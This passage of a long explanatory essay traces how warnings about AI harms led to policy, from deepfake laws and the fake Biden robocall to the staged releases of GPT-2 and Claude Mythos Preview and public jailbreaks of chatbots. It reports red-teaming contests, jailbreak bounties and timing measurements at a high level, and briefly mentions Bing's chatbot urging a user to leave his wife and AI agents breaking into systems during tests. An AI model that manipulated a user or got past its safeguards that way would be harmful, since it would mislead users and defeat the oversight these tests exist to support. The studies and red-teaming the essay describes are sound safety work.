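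The Take It Down Act may also lead platforms to remove lawful images. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups objected that 48 hours leaves platforms little time to check a complaint, so they will tend to remove whatever someone reports. The Act has no penalty for false reports. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works with victims and had long wanted Congress to make sharing such images a federal crime, opposed the removal rule for similar reasons. Trump gave the critics an example when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. It is still unclear whether platforms have removed much lawful material since May, and a platform that ignored the rule would have left victims' images online.

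### The fake Biden call

On Sunday 21 January 2024, just before the Swift images spread, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The state's presidential primary was two days away, and the call told them to save their vote for November. Politicians had feared this kind of deepfake since 2018. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Reporters had the recording within a day, and it became national news.

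Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with commercial voice-cloning software. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI in elections, and boasted of getting about $5 million worth of media attention and regulatory action by spending $500. There are reasons to doubt that this was his motive. He had been working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, whose campaign said it knew nothing of the call. He let the call's false instructions to voters stand through election day, which a public warning did not require, and came forward only five weeks after the call, once the magician had told NBC News about the job.

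The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, responded on 8 February by ruling that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The ruling took effect immediately, 18 days after the call, whereas the Take It Down Act came 16 months after the Swift images.

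The FCC could act that quickly for three reasons. Congress had already banned the conduct, so the FCC only had to interpret one word, which didn't require the long procedure for a new regulation. It had also opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, mainly because of scams in which criminals imitate a relative's voice. And in mid-January, days before the fake Biden call, 26 state attorneys general had urged it to adopt the same interpretation. The call probably determined when the FCC ruled, but the FCC might well have reached the same result some months later without it.

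The ruling also changed less than the headlines suggested, because the 1991 Act already covered prerecorded messages like Kramer's, whether the voice was human or AI. The ruling matters more for AI voices that hold live conversations. Its legal force has weakened slightly since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretations of the Act, but a judge would still have trouble ruling that a cloned voice isn't "artificial".

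Authorities pursued Kramer under other laws. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million for faking the caller ID, under a law that Congress passed in 2010. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary had not been a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC fine.

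The same call led to little action where no statute applied so clearly. The FCC proposed in July 2024 that broadcasters disclose AI in political advertisements, but it did not adopt the rule before the election. The Federal Election Commission declined that September to write new rules on AI in campaigns.

Yet Europe also had a law before the Grok images, and the Commission's investigation was still open more than ten months after it began. The FCC had a legal question that it could answer on its own, and no large company stood to lose from the answer. The Commission has to establish what X knew and what it should have done. X can afford to fight, and the American government is pressing Europe to relax its platform rules.

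## Models held back from release: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

By the time people complained about the deepfakes, anyone could already use the tools that made them. A developer that expects misuse can act earlier by releasing smaller versions of a model first, or by giving selected users access first. Researchers call this staged release. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics accused both companies of calling a product dangerous to advertise it.

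Specialists had foreseen both kinds of harm. In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make propaganda and personalised phishing cheaper and to speed up the search for software flaws. They also suggested that AI researchers assess risks before publishing and share some work only with selected groups. The 26 included Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who all worked on the GPT-2 announcement a year later. Clark and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

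### GPT-2 in four sizes

A language model like GPT-2 learns to predict the next word of a text and can then continue any opening a user gives it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Versions with more parameters generally wrote more coherently. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

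The evidence was a set of text samples. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* quotes the best known, in which GPT-2 continued an invented news story about unicorns that spoke English. OpenAI said it had chosen the samples by hand. About half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical ones and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Readers could see that the best samples were fluent, but without access to the full model they couldn't find out whether anyone would use such text to deceive people on a large scale, or whether it would be cheaper than paying people to write.

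In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision on GPT-2 again in six months. It adopted staged release in May and had published all four sizes of the model by November.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

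The scores come from surveys by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who asked people to rate news stories written by GPT-2. In an earlier test, they had picked the most readable outputs by hand, but they then switched to an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that people found the medium model's stories credible about 66% of the time, and those of the two largest models about 75% of the time, much the same as real *New York Times* articles. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story was plausible.

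OpenAI treated the small gap between its two largest models as a reason to release the largest. By the same reasoning, the August release was riskier than the November one, since it raised the score by 0.65 points rather than 0.19.

OpenAI also trained a detector that could tell the largest model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy, which it considered too low to rely on alone. If a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector misclassified about 5% of each kind, it would flag 95 of the machine's posts and 495 posts by people. About five in six of the flagged posts would therefore be human writing.

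Staff at OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no code and no sign that the people involved had the skill to do it. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media attention after the announcement had caused the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, a few people had got the idea from the warning. The monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals. A research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing until it produced consistent propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible.

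Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published their own version in August, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other groups had released larger language models. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the method and released smaller versions.

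Similar models had been public since August, and OpenAI saw no serious misuse of those either, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence of whether holding back GPT-2 worked. GPT-2 was probably not useful enough to propagandists. The general fear that language models would be used for propaganda was better founded. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its later models, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

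### Rehearsal or publicity

The EFF complained in 2019 that OpenAI had given a few journalists the full GPT-2 model before publishing its research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described many critics' theory that reporters would cover the research more if it sounded dangerous, and that the coverage would make OpenAI better known and its safety work seem more valuable. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was trying to create hype, and objected that withholding the model made the results harder to verify. People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased that a laboratory had started the discussion, even if this model was not especially risky.

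OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it needed money. It set up a for-profit arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Nobody has shown that the GPT-2 coverage helped bring in that investment.

Another objection was that secrecy would leave people unprepared. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay calling for release, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which has done less harm than people feared because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. The comparison works less well for abuse than for fakes meant only to deceive, because the sexual deepfakes showed that a fake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

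OpenAI defended holding back GPT-2 as an experiment. It admitted that the decision might be wrong for this model, but argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing dangerous work. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat*, Amanda Askell and Brundage, both then at OpenAI, said the company was being cautious because it was not confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. The engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release was not very useful in itself, because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent for later projects.

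OpenAI learned some practical lessons from the GPT-2 rehearsal. It shared the larger models with four research groups, and negotiating each legal agreement took a long time. It also had little idea how close other laboratories were to building something similar, which determines how much time a delay can gain. Few companies followed the precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry chose instead to test models, add safeguards and release them. Stability AI did try a staged release in 2022, first offering its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

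### Thousands of software flaws

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it alongside more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They would look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before attackers had a comparable tool.

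Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Participants who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write a program that exploits it. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had improved at both steps, but Anthropic was more worried about the second. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the model could join several small weaknesses into a complete attack, and that this ability was a main reason for the limited release. In one of Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, its previous model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

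Outsiders could check some of this at once, because Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already repaired, and any specialist could see the mistakes in the old code. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem.

Most of the thousands of flaws were still unrepaired in April, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. For many of them, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a document without revealing its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A hash proves that Anthropic had written the document by then, but readers had to wait for the repairs to judge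 whether the flaw was real or serious.

The most useful early check came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network and tested models on a 32-step attack against it, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

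### Doubts about the size of the advance

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, expressed the most specific doubts. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the AI tools his project had already used. The security company AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is much easier if someone has already picked out the code that contains it, so this result is weaker than it may sound.

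The AI research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Its index combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model exploits security flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of those who saw no difference between the two models had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

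The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The curl result supports this possibility, although curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and had few flaws left to find.

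Other developers had noticed better AI-generated security reports before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, said such reports had been almost worthless until they suddenly became good about a month earlier. His account supports Anthropic's general warning, but makes it less likely that Mythos Preview alone had created the danger.

### Bank chiefs and an executive order

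The first known government response came on the day of the announcement, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to a meeting in Washington. They wanted the banks to know about the risk and prepare for it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported the meeting three days later. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a bank's own systems, although one involved a flaw that could let a hostile website read data from a victim's banking page.

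Public alarm can hardly have caused a meeting held that day. Anthropic had already been talking to officials about the model, so the officials were probably acting on a private warning. The meeting imposed no requirements, but the people attending could order their own companies to check their systems.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, which had required developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But by May 2026 the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release, and the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test theirs, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

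Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the change to Mythos. The article, which disclosed that its writer's fiancé worked at Anthropic, also reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. Critics of the review feared that the government would use it to refuse models whose answers it disliked, or to demand favours from their makers.

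The change may have begun earlier. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites an anonymous source who said that a security framework was in preparation before Mythos came out. But under that framework, the Pentagon would have tested AI systems used by federal, state and local governments, whereas the later order covered access to commercial models before their release. One source's account of a different plan is weak evidence that the order would have come without Mythos. It does suggest that officials had ideas ready, as do the earlier order and the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had survived under a new name. This may explain how the White House produced an order within eight weeks.

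Industry pressure weakened the executive order before Trump signed it. He was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) cites reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had telephoned him. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the final text gave 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

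Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June without a ceremony. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The 30-day period comes before the model goes to those partners, although news reports often described it as 30 days before public release.

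The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence or permit. Most of its other provisions concern defence, including a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The order sets deadlines for agencies and invites developers to participate voluntarily.

### Release, ban and reversal

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking tasks than the preview. It also released Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards, to the public. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, summed up seven years of the same routine in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release." He noted that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had jumped, and that Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement.

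Marcus is right about the people and the incentive. But Anthropic wrote in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output, so the June release followed its stated plan, if rather quickly. Two months without incident also don't show that the preview was harmless, because the public did not have it. GPT-5.5 is better evidence for his view, because its launch led to no catastrophe and it was close enough to Mythos Preview on several tests that some people considered them equals.

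Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies. The order had seemed to rule out such a step. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. On 26 June it said the government had allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

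The ban did not legally contradict the order, because the order's promise not to require licences does not mention export controls, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out. The ban was binding but lasted only 18 days, and it locked out people who were trying to repair software. The European Union had been offered access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Chatham House also objected that a restriction at release does nothing to slow the development of such models. OpenAI initially gave its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request, so developers were under pressure that the order itself did not impose.

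### Rules the public cannot read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that large companies had read the rules, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out.

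In mid-October the text was still unpublished. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to take the safety of AI systems on trust.

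The tests could show attackers which methods work, which is a good reason to classify them, but that reason does not apply to the rules about who must be told what, and when. Without access to those rules, outsiders going into December could not tell how many models companies had submitted, whether 30 days was long enough, or whether a test had ever changed a release. Anthropic and OpenAI took their undisclosed cryptographic attacks to the government first, but they might well have done that without an order.

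Selective access has lasted longer than any of the restrictions. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three access levels for security professionals who can show that they qualify, and moved the members of Project Glasswing into it.

### Why the second warning got a response

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence outsiders could check | Fluent samples, but no proof of harm | Repaired flaws and British government tests |
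| Likely victims | Readers in general | Banks, software makers and their customers |
| Remedy | Imperfect detectors and more sceptical readers | Repairs to each flaw |
| Developer's interest | Reputation and future funding | Those, and sales of the model |

The two warnings differ in every row, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. By 2026, AI had also become far more important to the economy and national security, so any warning from a leading laboratory would have reached more powerful people.

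Bessent and Powell met the bankers before the British institute had reported any results, so its tests cannot explain that first response, though they may have contributed to the later order. The bankers represented a specific group of likely victims who could afford to protect themselves and would lose money if they did not. Nobody could have called a similar meeting about GPT-2, because misleading text harms readers in general and no single company could fix it. Software makers, by contrast, could fix the flaws in their own products, much as Fiat Chrysler could with its radios.

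Commercial interest did not prevent a response, although Anthropic had much more to gain in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic lost some sales by holding back the model, which is a reason to believe its warning. The loss was smaller than it looks, since free credits cost less to provide than their list price suggests and may turn users into paying customers. The programmer Simon Willison called such a warning a great way to build buzz, but expected that the caution was justified this time.

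A warning from an interested party is weaker evidence than an independent one, but it is still evidence. Suppose one in five such dangers is real, and a developer would announce a real danger 90% of the time and an exaggerated one 50% of the time. The odds that the danger is real start at 1 to 4, and the announcement multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, which raises the probability to about 31%. That is just short of the one third at which the fix in the earlier example became worth making. If an independent test then succeeded, and success was five times as likely with a real danger as with an exaggerated one, the probability would rise to about 69%.

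These numbers are invented, but they show why outside testing matters more than arguments about a company's motives. In 2026 a government institute could use its existing hacking exercises to compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. In 2019 researchers could measure whether readers believed GPT-2's stories, but nobody had a comparable test of whether it would make a propaganda campaign cheaper or more effective.

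## Public jailbreaks of chatbots

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public only once it had safeguards in place. A jailbreak is an input that gets past such safeguards and makes an AI model produce output they are meant to block. People have been posting jailbreaks since the first days of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and few technical weaknesses have been demonstrated in public so many times.

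Researchers already knew that people could fool machine-learning systems, which learn from examples. By 2004 they were studying how spammers would get around filters that learned to recognise spam. In 2013 a team led by Christian Szegedy of Google showed that image-recognition programs misidentified photographs that had been altered too slightly for anyone to notice. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. In August 2022 Anthropic released a collection of nearly 39,000 attempts by hired testers to draw harmful answers from language models. On the day it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI warned that the chatbot would sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

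### Screenshots and overnight repairs

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Within two days, users were sharing screenshots of it explaining how to make a petrol bomb and answering other requests it was supposed to refuse. OpenAI soon blocked many of the inputs in the screenshots, and users posted new ones.

Microsoft moved even faster in February 2023. On 16 February, a *New York Times* columnist published a long conversation in which the company's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations the next day and began to relax the limit within a week. This was closer to a malfunction than a jailbreak, but Microsoft responded in a similar way, by stopping the behaviour people had seen.

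These are among the shortest delays between a demonstration and a fix, but the fixes were narrow. A language model learns from a vast amount of text, some of it dangerous, and developers then train it to refuse certain requests. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. The model still has the underlying ability to answer the requests it was trained to refuse. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. A developer can block one input in an afternoon, but users can phrase the same request in many other ways.

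More than three years later, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, took much the same view of prompt injection, a related weakness in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a web page. He thought it was impossible to prevent in general, though developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that nobody had proved it was impossible, and that a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

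### Las Vegas, August 2023

The White House backed a more orderly showcase at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, and the director of its science office, Arati Prabhakar, attended. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied language models. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, or about 74 each. The organisers reported in *Generative Red Team Challenge* that about 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day and that 220 students from 18 states took part.

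Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. They tried to get the chatbots to produce political misinformation, demographic bias, security breaches or claims of sentience. One task was to make a model claim a qualification that could mislead people, such as being a licensed therapist. A participant interviewed by Michigan Public (2023) had obtained detailed advice on secretly following someone, including the use of Apple's AirTag trackers.

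Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared data with the White House and the Congressional AI Caucus that month. The full public report came out on 3 April 2024, almost eight months after the contest. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* described it as a rare attempt to examine how common such failures were instead of relying on anecdotes. Contestants had found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules and much easier to make them state falsehoods. Judges accepted about three quarters of the submitted attempts to produce bad mathematics and about three fifths of the attempts to produce false geography.

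Delaying publication gives companies time to repair flaws. In coordinated disclosure, for example, researchers tell a firm about a flaw privately before publishing it. But by April 2024 Google and Anthropic had already released new generations of their models, so the public was reading about products that were partly out of date. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) also pointed out that the exercise had covered only text. Fake voices and images were becoming a bigger worry at the time.

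The contest probably had little influence on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The policy was already taking shape in July, before the contest, when leading companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) described the next year's event as less flashy. Participants examined a single model and practised reporting its flaws, instead of looking for individual inputs that would embarrass several companies. This format was probably more useful to developers, but it gave journalists less to show.

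### Prizes for breaking safeguards

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Claude chatbot protected by new classifiers, which were meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

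The UK AI Security Institute backed a larger challenge that year with the security company Gray Swan. Participants found 62,000 vulnerabilities, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The institute compared how often the competition's attacks succeeded against each model with that model's score on a test of scientific knowledge. Differences in the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted. Smarter models were not reliably safer, so developers could not expect the problem to disappear as their products improved.

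Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, people made about 100,000 attempts to bypass its safeguards through a public programme that rewards people for finding jailbreaks. SC Media reports that roughly 1,000 hours of effort produced two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, but no universal one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

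### Minutes and hours of expert time

The best evidence that developers have made lasting improvements comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff pose as attackers. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but finding them had become harder in some areas. The first two rows below come from that report and describe leading systems released six months apart. The later results come from SC Media and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

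| System | Type of request | Expert effort |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later system, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, single requests | A few hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, several steps | About 2 days, without completing a long attack |

The British government described the change in the first two rows as a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only two systems and one kind of request. A researcher explained in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, as Grok's image tool later did.

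The hours also measure how long specialists took to find a technique for the first time. The testers needed only ten minutes for the earlier system because somebody had already published a jailbreak. If someone publishes the seven-hour technique, the next person may need only minutes too, at least until the company blocks it. The figures also don't show whether the answers were accurate, whether a beginner could have used them, or how many people are trying. The institute warned that its time on Fable 5 did not measure how robust the safeguards were, because it had tested under a tight deadline and had to adapt its methods. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

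Developers' own tests point the same way. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. On its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company also retests new models against jailbreaks found earlier, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains, so an old example should not start working again unnoticed. But 91.5% is less comforting against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had a separate 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be:

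*1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%*

Real attempts are not independent, and a company can suspend an account that keeps making them, so the true figure could be much lower.

Viral screenshots probably did not drive this investment. If they had, safeguards would be strongest against the rude, bizarre or embarrassing answers that people like to share. Companies have instead concentrated on biology and, more recently, hacking, where a successful jailbreak could do the most damage. The difference is partly technical, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a company can block such requests without annoying many customers. The screenshots did not set the priorities, though they may have persuaded managers that users would attack any safeguard.

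The cost of jailbreaking a model also varies greatly among companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. In its weakest area, Grok could be jailbroken for $24. An attacker can choose the model that is easier to jailbreak, if it is capable enough for the purpose.

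### The jailbreak that took a model offline

Binding rules on jailbreaks remain scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attackers and document the results, but it sets no minimum for how long a jailbreak must take or how much it must cost. Legislators strengthened the Act's rules for such models after ChatGPT appeared, but the chatbot's sudden popularity explains that at least as well as the screenshots do.

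The most forceful government response followed a private report. On the evening of Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon called US officials to report that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within about a day of Amazon's call, officials had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and then imposed the export controls that led it to shut off access for everyone.

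By Anthropic's account, Amazon's findings were modest. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, for one of them, written code showing how to exploit it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product, and that the same standard would stop nearly all releases by leading developers. In later tests, Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

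The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while officials worried about the model behind the safeguards, which they considered more dangerous than any competitor's. If a small gap in the safeguards suggests a larger one, the officials had reason for concern even though the flaws were minor. But they had no published standard for deciding when a gap was serious enough.

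Before access returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique reported by Amazon more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users had already complained about this problem. A researcher at IBM, for example, found that Fable refused to read a security-related blog post. So even the government's strongest intervention ended with a fix for one technique, although Anthropic also promised officials earlier access for testing and set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

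### Why another jailbreak is hardly news

Frequent demonstrations can become less persuasive, partly because of what they show. Someone who wanted to make a petrol bomb in 2022 could find instructions without ChatGPT, and the easiest success at DEF CON was getting a chatbot to make mathematical errors. Viewers who see that a forbidden answer is harmless or available elsewhere may reasonably conclude that little is at stake.

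Jailbreaks are also harder for readers to check than the bicycle lock flaw, which cyclists could test with a pen for as long as they had the locks. A reader who tries last week's jailbreak will often get a refusal, and the screenshot of the original is easy to fake. The company can truthfully say that it has fixed the problem in the screenshot, and outsiders will struggle to show that the underlying weakness remains.

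After enough jailbreaks, people come to expect them. When Fable 5's safeguards failed within days, a reader commenting on *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) wrote that a well-known hacker had already beaten just about every other model, so this one was "not a surprise". Readers of a security blog aren't typical, so their boredom is weak evidence of how the general public reacts. Some writers on AI risk fear that even experts who see weak early warning signs will learn to dismiss later ones.

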